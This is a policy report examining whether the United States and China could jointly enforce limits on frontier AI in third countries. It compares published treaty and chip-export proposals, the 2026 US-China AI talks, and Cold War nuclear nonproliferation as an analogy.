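# Could the United States and China enforce limits on AI in other countries?

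## What would it mean for the United States and China to enforce AI limits on other countries?

Companies in the United States and China do most frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable AI systems, so any international limit on that work would have to include both governments. But an agreement between only those two would leave every other country free to continue. If American and Chinese developers stopped at an agreed limit while a company or government programme elsewhere kept going, the two countries would lose their lead, and the technology they had agreed to hold back would still be developed, only later. To achieve more than a delay, they would have to bring the remaining countries into the agreement, and some might join only under pressure.

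Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives their rough estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years".

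The estimate of a couple of years is a judgement. Scher and colleagues give it in a single sentence, cite one earlier work, show no calculation and do not name the developer they have in mind. It covers only the time a follower would need to reach the point where the leaders had stopped, and they say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The follower's speed would depend heavily on whether it could buy chips freely and hire researchers who had lost their jobs in the halt. A follower used to copying the leaders might also slow down once it had no one to copy. The estimate dates from 2025, and the ranking of the followers may have changed since. The argument for enforcement does not need a precise number, because Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A delay of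 one year or of five would fall far short of that.

In this report, a third country is any state other than the United States and China, whether or not it has joined their AI agreement. Coercion means making a state change course by threatening or inflicting harm, from denied exports and sanctions to sabotage and force. Joint enforcement means that the United States and China both use coercion to uphold the agreement, or at least that neither obstructs the other's coercion. China could therefore take part without ever sanctioning anyone, for example by declining to sell chips or give diplomatic cover to a state that the United States was pressuring.

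### What the limits would apply to

A developer makes an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters (hundreds of billions of numbers, in the larger models) until the model performs well. AI chips are processors specialised for training and running models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, a model from the American company OpenAI.

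Plans for enforcement start from chips because training a large model in weeks takes thousands of them, and only a few firms make the most advanced ones. An H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a developer might get half of that in practice. At that speed, sixteen H100s would take roughly sixteen years to repeat the DeepSeek-R1 training run, and four thousand would take a little over three weeks. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so four thousand would cost about $125 million, which many governments and large companies could afford. Cost alone would therefore not stop a third country from training a model of that size, but refusing to sell it the chips might. The largest training runs take many times more computation, so cost also limits who can do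 them.

Controlling chips would still leave other countries ways to develop capable AI. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computation each year, which is why they would restrict some research as well as training. Countries could also use open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them. Governments cannot recall these parameters once people around the world have copied them. A third country that starts from a published model also avoids most of the expense of the original training run.

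### Three designs

An agreement to limit AI could take at least three forms, and the prospects of enforcing it differ a good deal between them.

| Design | What the United States and China do themselves | What they demand of third countries |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on others only | Continue advanced AI development | Stay below a line that the two powers cross |
| Limits on all | Restrict their own development and let others check | Keep to the same line and accept the same checks |
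| Limits on non-state actors | Keep dangerous AI from criminals, terrorists and other private groups | Do likewise on their own territory, while government programmes continue |

The United States and China would give up least if the limits applied only to other countries. Neither would have to close a laboratory or admit a foreign inspector, and each would keep the economic and military gains from AI. Other countries would have to accept lasting inferiority to two states that had given up nothing, and they would have good reason to ask why a system too dangerous for France or South Korea was safe in the United States or China. The two powers would also have to accept each other's progress, which the arrangement would not slow. For Scher and colleagues, the arrangement would therefore not address the main danger, which is that people lose control of a superintelligent system, whoever builds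 it.

The design also fits poorly with what Beijing says in public. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, a report from the briefing. China was not part of that agreement, and its government might view one between itself and the United States differently, but it would have to justify the arrangement to the developing countries whose support it seeks.

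Limits that applied to every country, including the United States and China, would require far more of the two powers. Scher and colleagues propose such limits and acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, verification (checking that each party keeps the agreement) could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. But the two powers could tell other countries that everyone faced the same rule. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both powers could attract nearly all other states, some of them reluctantly, through its influence and through benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would reserve sanctions for cases where persuasion failed.

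That expectation depends heavily on political will. Scher and colleagues assume a coalition whose leaders are already very worried about superintelligence, and they concede that the will for their agreement does not yet exist. Great powers find it hard to give up what they see as a source of strength. Trump made this point about nuclear weapons in November, after three-way talks with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in which he had promoted the idea of limiting them. According to *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he said it is very hard for anyone to announce that they have 4,000 warheads and will give up half.

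Limits on non-state actors would be the easiest for other countries to accept. Few governments want terrorists or criminal gangs to have AI that can help them build weapons or break into hospitals' computers, so most would lose little by agreeing. The United States and China would need to coerce only states that sheltered such groups or failed to police their own companies. Open-weight models would make the limits hard to enforce, because terrorists can download them too. Effective limits would have to stop developers from publishing their most dangerous models, and companies in both countries regularly publish models. The limits also wouldn't cover state programmes. A third government could build whatever AI it liked as long as it kept the result out of private hands, and the United States and China would have no agreed grounds for stopping it.

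### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said one aim of cooperation on AI was to keep advanced models out of the hands of non-state actors. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two governments and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by DigiChina at Stanford University, were less sure what the new channels for consultation would deliver.

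In September, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then came to Washington on a state visit, and each side issued its own account of the outcome. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passages in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's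 name does not mean that the talks concern superintelligence as Scher and colleagues use the word. The Chinese account, in the state news agency Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two items but calls the technology AI.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then negotiate a threshold for informing each other. A duty to punish a third country's breaches would also require a shared definition of a breach, evidence that both sides accepted, and a decision about who acts.

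According to the September fact sheet, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon and that no country may impose tolls on international waterways. So the two governments are sometimes willing to declare together what another state must not do. They made no such declaration about AI, however, and a declaration is much weaker than a joint programme of sanctions.

Expectations for November were modest. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she did not expect major breakthroughs, though even a small agreement could give later cooperation a foundation. Her colleague Kyle Chan thought the two sides would concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a cyberattack that an AI system launches by accident, forcing a hospital to close. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suggested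 that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States leads in AI while China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University hoped only for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit organisation. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping AI under human judgement, and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents. He warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Everything on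 his agenda concerned what the two countries would do at home or tell each other.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their conversation seems to have made up most of the AI exchange due that month. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described promises of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still carried a note that the next round of the dialogue was set for November and did not mention that a session had taken place. Abiri proposed that the two governments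 next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Bessent described the most specific result of the talks after his return. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. If the understanding is binding at all, it would apply only to the American and Chinese armed forces, not to other countries.

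None of these statements commits either government to enforcing AI limits on other states, or even proposes discussing it. Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors comes closest, but it is directed at private groups rather than states. The talks are relevant only indirectly. Two governments that cannot tell each other about an accident are unlikely to manage a joint pressure campaign, and an incident channel could give their officials some practice in working together.

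The United States is using the most obvious tool of enforcement, its control over chips, against its prospective partner. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The new rules therefore apply in third countries, where their purpose is to keep China from using the chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the latter threatened countermeasures. Bessent described the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. An official who sees Chinese models as part of the threat would have to change his outlook considerably before asking China to help enforce limits on other countries.

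Limits on all countries would require restraining American developers, which Trump has shown little appetite for. The Straits Times reported that around the time of the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He sounded more open to limits after Shenzhen, telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety's sake and would work on sensible rules together. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that he told NBC they both favoured at least some minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump answered that they had not discussed definitions.

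## How would the published proposals deal with countries that refuse to join?

So far, the detailed designs for enforcement have come from researchers. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would limit AI in all countries. A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips, might then face sanctions, and could eventually face sabotage or airstrikes. The treaty has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

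### The ceilings, and the price of staying out

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned would have to open the code and data to review, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, so that nobody could rework the published ones on a large scale.

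Members would also have to put any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running efficiently in a low-precision number format, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. People with small, unmonitored clusters could therefore experiment but could not easily train a forbidden model.

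These ceilings would apply to all members, but the United States and China would control them at first, as the only members of an Executive Council. The council would act by consensus to set policy and appoint the head of a technical body that tracked chips and kept a list of permitted training methods. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could later admit other powerful states. Until then, a laboratory in Brazil, Japan or California would need the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized training run.

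Article I would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It refers to Articles V and VII for the details, but the working rule is in Article VI, which would forbid members to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, without the technical body's authorisation. The body would presume approval for chip sales between members and denial for sales to non-members. The rule has no minimum quantity, so a university in a non-member state could expect a refusal even if it ordered a single H100, although a resident of a member state could keep a dozen without telling anyone.

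Article VI would also affect much more than AI. Members would need authorisation to send non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the main processors of most current phones and laptops. The text sets no presumption against such sales, so the technical body could approve or delay them. That would give the United States and China a way to put pressure on a country's whole economy, although Scher and colleagues do not discuss using it that way.

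The same rules are meant to attract members, since a country that joined could keep buying, making and using AI chips under supervision. A country that refused could at first still rent computing power in member countries' monitored data centres. If it kept refusing, members could end the rentals and then cut off its online access to AI models. The rules would also make it difficult for a country to join, build up an industry and then leave. Both council members would have to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment, even between member countries. A departing country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

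Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate membership. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

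Refusing to export chips does nothing about the ones a country already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip normally lasts only a few years, but that might be long enough for a determined government. Under their six-stage timetable, the full agreement takes effect at the fourth stage, after joint declarations, information exchanges and verification trials. A government that expected to refuse could use the earlier stages to stockpile chips.

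### Who would decide on sanctions and force

Under Article I, each member must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to stop work towards superintelligence in non-member states. The corresponding article of the NPT is weaker, because it commits the nuclear powers not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons but does not oblige them to tolerate one another's pressure on a state that tries to. Scher and colleagues wanted a stronger duty because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

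China could meet this duty by standing aside, but the text does not make clear what that would require. The steps that should normally come before force include an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where China has a veto. The draft does not specify whether using that veto would count as impeding a reasonable measure, or who would decide what was reasonable.

Evidence about a non-member would have to come mainly from spying, because the country would have no duty to admit inspectors. Article X encourages members to help detect dangerous work in such countries but does not oblige them to. Proving intent would be easier, because under Article II members are to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That assumption would cover a government that trained a large model to run its tax office as well as one trying to overtake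 the United States. Article XI does not give non-members the hearing that members get under the draft's procedure for disputes. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the council can help settle the matter.

Article XII sets out what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes to disable or destroy AI hardware. Any member could take them against any state if there was credible evidence that the state was building superintelligence or was about to start. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and diplomacy would come first, except in emergencies. Any Protective Action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to name its targets publicly, state what would make it stop, and stop once the threat had gone. It could not take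 territory or overthrow a government. Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, a reading that the target would surely contest.

Suppose American intelligence finds a forbidden training run in a country close to China, and China doubts the evidence or wants more time for diplomacy. The draft does not require the council to agree before anyone acts, so the United States could strike alone. China would have to refrain from retaliating only if the strike was necessary and proportionate. The council would review that afterwards, apparently by consensus. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, but does not define "proactive." If the review does need consensus, the United States could block a ruling against the strike and China could block a ruling in its favor, leaving unsettled whether China was free to retaliate.

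This arrangement prevents either power from using its veto to stop the other from acting, which matters if a training run could become dangerous within weeks. But it would leave the two nuclear powers with no agreed way to settle their most dangerous kind of disagreement. Every member would also have the right to act, including one with a long-standing grudge against the suspect. The ban on using Protective Actions as a pretext addresses that danger, but only the same two-member council could enforce it. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that spelling out the consequences strengthens deterrence.

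The draft gives less attention to the opposite failure, in which nobody acts. Members may take Protective Actions but are not required to. The United States and China could each overlook a forbidden project in a friendly country. If that country were a member, either could also block an inspection there, because the council approves inspections by consensus. A country harmed by this favouritism could still act alone, but few could strike a state under Chinese or American protection.

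### Designs that rely on withholding chips and models

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting frontier development continue and regulating it through the supply of chips. An international agency would set safety and security standards and check whether states complied. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards. Belfield models this rule on the NPT, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards.

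The agreement would need few active participants, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks these countries would have good reason to take part, because if they regulated their own AI companies, they would not want to equip a "compute haven" where developers could escape the rules. A country that complied would get chips and the agency's help in building skills and computing infrastructure. One that refused would go without, but could reapply once it met the standards.

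Belfield's agreement would cover much less than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and he would not regulate ordinary processors. Extra scrutiny would begin at 10²⁶ FLOP of training, a common regulatory threshold when he wrote, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban training at a hundredth of that size. A third country would find Belfield's terms far easier to accept, because it could train models as large as anyone else's if it submitted to the checks.

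China's place in the scheme is the main difficulty for joint enforcement. Belfield sees advantages in including China in the agency but thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, given the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at American export controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then be the most important country the exporters were trying to influence. He argues that the agreement would at least offer Beijing a way to regain access to chips. But Scher and colleagues note that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. If its output grew while China remained outside the agreement, China could supply the countries that the exporters had turned away, which would make the penalty for refusing to join much weaker.

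Belfield also argues that countries cannot get around a chip cutoff by stockpiling, because new chips improve so quickly that old ones soon stop being competitive. That is true only while the leaders keep developing better chips. The draft treaty would restrict research into better AI chips, so a stockpile would go out of date much more slowly. Denying chips is therefore a stronger threat in a scheme that lets AI progress continue than in one that halts it.

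He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and attempts to build rival supply chains. He also expects resentment like that toward the NPT, because the agreement would allow only some states to have a dangerous capability. Large chip importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the rules. The division between states would be sharper if governments also adopted another idea in his paper, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs themselves.

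*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), an essay on the legal website Lawfare, also starts with a coalition of the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to keep non-members from undercutting either commitment. Sharing would give other countries more to lose by refusing and make the hierarchy easier for them to accept, but the founding coalition would leave out China, as Belfield expects his agency would.

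*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims its nonproliferation measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers from delivering them to such actors. They would also protect the parameters of the most capable models from theft and encourage AI companies to build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use. When applied to terrorists, these measures have the same broad appeal as any limits on non-state actors.

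Because the definition includes pariah states, however, the plan would also hold some governments to limits on AI that the great powers themselves exceed. Hendrycks and colleagues do not name those governments in their definition, and Washington and Beijing would probably draw up different lists. North Korea and Iran are pariahs to the United States but have long had working relations with China.

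For larger states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence. They argue that any country that tried to dominate AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by physical attack on data centres, and that fear of this would restrain everyone. Each government would act for itself, so the United States and China would not need to agree on a target. Article XII of the draft treaty would give a similar practice a legal basis, and other members would also promise not to retaliate.

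| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who acts against outsiders | What compliant states receive | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | All members, including the United States and China | Any member, alone or with others | Supervised use of AI chips and the right to make them | Limits on all |
| Belfield | Chip exporters, and states that want their chips | The United States and allied exporters, by refusing sales | Advanced chips and technical help | Limits on all, probably without China |
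| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies | Coalition members together | A share in the benefits of AI | Limits on all, led by the United States and its allies |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | States that hold advanced chips and models | Each state, through its own controls | Less danger from terrorists | Limits on non-state actors, extended to small pariah states |

Only the draft treaty puts the United States and China jointly in charge of the rules for other countries. The allied schemes have more practical groundwork because they extend existing export controls, but those controls were designed largely to hold China back.

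### Would well-informed governments need coercing at all?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a treaty against superintelligence would hardly need enforcing. People who favour racing usually assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. From these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous for everyone in it. Rivals might attack the leading project before it succeeded. If the project succeeded, its makers might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, and even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power at home. A government that understood these dangers would prefer to hold back as long as it was reasonably confident that others were doing the same. The treaty would therefore mainly need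 checks good enough to provide that confidence.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion still leaves room for coercion. They write that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough". A government that holds back for fear of attack is responding to a threat, even if nobody has stated it. Their claim is better read as a prediction that states would seldom have to carry out the threat.

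The prediction depends heavily on every government seeing the danger the same way. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that they assume this without arguing for it, because their purpose is to show that the case for racing undermines itself. This is a fair answer to someone who already believes the assumptions, but it applies much less to a government that doubts them, which is the kind most likely to refuse to join.

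In one example from the proposals, a government's decision to build superintelligence depends on the risks it perceives. Suppose American leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build it. They also believe that if they don't, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which they fear equally. If they care only about survival, they would build, because 10% is the lower risk. An agreement with good verification could reduce the 20% to, for example, 2%, and the same leaders would then hold back. But a government that put its own chance of losing control at 1% would still build, which would be rational given its beliefs.

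People who have studied the question disagree by this much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks, which implies that most respondents put the chance lower. Governments get advice from both sides, and some leaders will prefer advisers who tell them the risk is small.

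Third countries would also find it harder to be sure that others were holding back. Katzke and Futerman model two players, the United States and China, each with satellites and large intelligence services to watch the other, but most states have neither. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would have to tell Washington and Beijing everything it learned but would not have to tell other members, who would have to take much of the two powers' compliance on trust.

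The number of governments matters too. If twenty countries could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 5% chance of deciding to take the risk, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. These figures are only illustrative, and governments that read the same research and watch the same accidents would not decide independently. Still, a dangerous system could be built even if nearly every government were persuaded not to build one. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want force available as a last resort, to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

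Even governments that agreed superintelligence was dangerous might object to the limits meant to prevent it. The ban Katzke and Futerman have in mind would cover only projects to build superintelligence. They doubt that arms control for AI in general would succeed, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling on training much lower, because nobody can say in advance which training run will prove dangerous. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A finance minister could accept that building superintelligence would be suicidal and still want the country's companies to train a model of that size for banks and hospitals. The United States and China would need to offer that country something in return, or threaten it.

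## How did the United States and the Soviet Union stop other states from getting nuclear weapons?

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union began using offers and threats to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while preparing for war with each other. This is the closest two rivals have come to enforcing a limit on the rest of the world. American intelligence officials at the time projected 10 to 15 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s, probably including allies such as Australia, Italy, Japan and West Germany, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021). President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. That same year the Defense Department expected eight more states to join the existing four, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

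Fewer states got nuclear weapons than forecast, but this does not prove that the superpowers stopped the others. The Defense Department's memo listed reasons why states might hold back without outside pressure, including the cost of the weapons and the lack of a military need for them. How much of the restraint was voluntary is important for AI because two governments can coerce only a limited number of others.

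The superpowers relied mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments began signing in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the members with nuclear weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their weapons in the meantime. In practice, it has come much closer to limiting only other states than to limiting all states.

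### A willing majority and a few holdouts

Scholars usually explain the NPT in one of two ways. Some see a grand bargain, in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for benefits and the assurance that their rivals would give it up too. Others see a cartel of nuclear powers imposing its will on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two explanations. They argue that the superpowers had to coerce some states, as a cartel would, but that this was feasible only because most states complied willingly under the bargain.

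In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of recent nuclear scholarship, Maddux and Macdonald explain a theory that divides states into three kinds. The two superpowers lose something whenever another state gets the bomb. Most other states would prefer a world where no new state gets nuclear weapons to one where many have them. A few want the bomb regardless of the wider consequences, and these potential spoilers are the states the superpowers have to police.

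Most states' willingness to forgo nuclear weapons depended on whether others did the same. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said it had no desire to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Stopping West Germany would therefore help to stop Sweden, without anyone having to threaten Sweden. Kaplow (2014) found a similar pattern in data on violations of the nonproliferation rules. When states hold back only if others do, past compliance with a treaty affects how well members comply later.

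Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers needed each other to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid being exploited. If Washington threatened a state with sanctions while Moscow offered it reactors and protection, Washington would bear the burden of applying pressure and Moscow might gain a client state. If each promised not to support states the other was pressuring, both countries' threats would be more effective, even if neither did more to enforce them.

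Until well into the 1960s, each superpower also saw advantages in letting certain allies get nuclear weapons while stopping its rival's allies from getting them. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Coe explained why both gave this up. If the United States let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would do the same for its own. Neither would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer depended on them for protection. Kennedy worried about this sequence when he said that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that by the time the superpowers agreed on the NPT later in the decade, France and China had shown them how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be.

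They call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made certain other states pay for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts of the theory combine. Suppose ten states could build nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose 3 units for every state that did. Suppose also that each additional state is harder to coerce, because the superpowers start with the easiest target and use up money and goodwill as they go. Coercing the first holdout takes 4 units, the second 5, and so on, or 3 + *k* for the *k*-th.

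| Holdout | Cost of coercing it | Loss the two superpowers avoid | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fourth | 7 | 6 | −1 |

Neither superpower would coerce a holdout alone, since it would give up 4 units to avoid losing 3. If they share the burden of coercing the first holdout equally, each gives up 2 units to avoid losing 3. Together they gain from coercing two states, break even on a third and would lose by coercing a fourth. Seven of the ten states must therefore comply willingly.

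Suppose ten states were considering nuclear weapons and the superpowers could coerce only three of them into going without. If only six of the others were willing to go without, one state would get the bomb. Some of the six might then reconsider, as Prime Minister Tage Erlander said Sweden would if West Germany got nuclear weapons. If one did, there would be five holdouts, and two of them would get the bomb. A small shortfall in voluntary compliance could therefore grow until the whole arrangement failed.

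The result also depends on both powers counting each new nuclear state as a loss. If the Soviet Union lost nothing when a particular state got nuclear weapons, the joint loss would fall from 6 to 3, less than the 4 needed to prevent it, and neither power would act. The same condition would be hard to meet for AI. The United States might see a powerful British or Japanese system as a gain for its own side, much as American officials once considered letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. It would have to conclude, as it eventually did about the bomb, that an ally's success would harm it too.

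To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They report that these reactions support the theory's predictions, and they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had doubted this effect. Coe adds in the roundtable that from the mid-1960s the United States opposed any other state getting the bomb, including states it merely suspected of being interested in the bomb or able to build it.

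But opposition can be half-hearted. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article, points out that both superpowers sometimes treated a nuclear programme with "benign neglect" and sometimes changed their attitude towards the same country. He thinks a theory that sorts states into nuclear and non-nuclear, regardless of period, has trouble explaining these differences.

### Matching the offer to the state

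Coe and Vaynman explain why the superpowers needed a willing majority. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, asks how the superpowers got one and why they treated some states so differently from others.

He models the world as pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. A state gains *z* from having a bomb when its rival has none, and building one costs *c*. A state that arms alone gets *z* − *c*, and its rival gets −*z*. If both arm, neither has an advantage and each gets −*c*. If neither arms, each gets 0. When *z* is larger than *c*, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by arming, whatever its rival does, but both are better off if neither arms than if both do.

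The superpowers can change the outcome in three ways. They can offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty, threaten a punishment *d* for staying out, and threaten a punishment *s* for any member they catch cheating. A state will join if the reward and the punishment for staying out together at least match what it would gain by arming:

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

Joining is not the same as complying. If a cheat escapes detection with probability *q*, a member will keep its promise only if

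*a* + *s* ≥ (*z* − *c*) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *z* is 10 and *c* is 4, so that arming is worth 6. If the superpowers threaten a punishment of 2 for staying out, they must offer a reward of 4 for joining. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the reward and the punishment for cheating must add up to at least 12, so the punishment must be at least 8. If inspectors miss only a tenth, a punishment of just under 3 is enough. Under an AI agreement, too, the United States and China would have to offer larger rewards or threaten larger punishments if secret training runs were harder to detect.

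The superpowers could spend less on rewards by threatening non-members more severely, but Verdier shows that harsher threats also bring in more reluctant states, which are more tempted to cheat. In the example, raising the punishment for staying out from 2 to 5 lets the superpowers cut the reward to 1, but if inspectors miss half of all cheating, the punishment for cheating must rise from 8 to 11. A government that joined an AI agreement only to escape sanctions would need closer watching than one that wanted the agreement to work.

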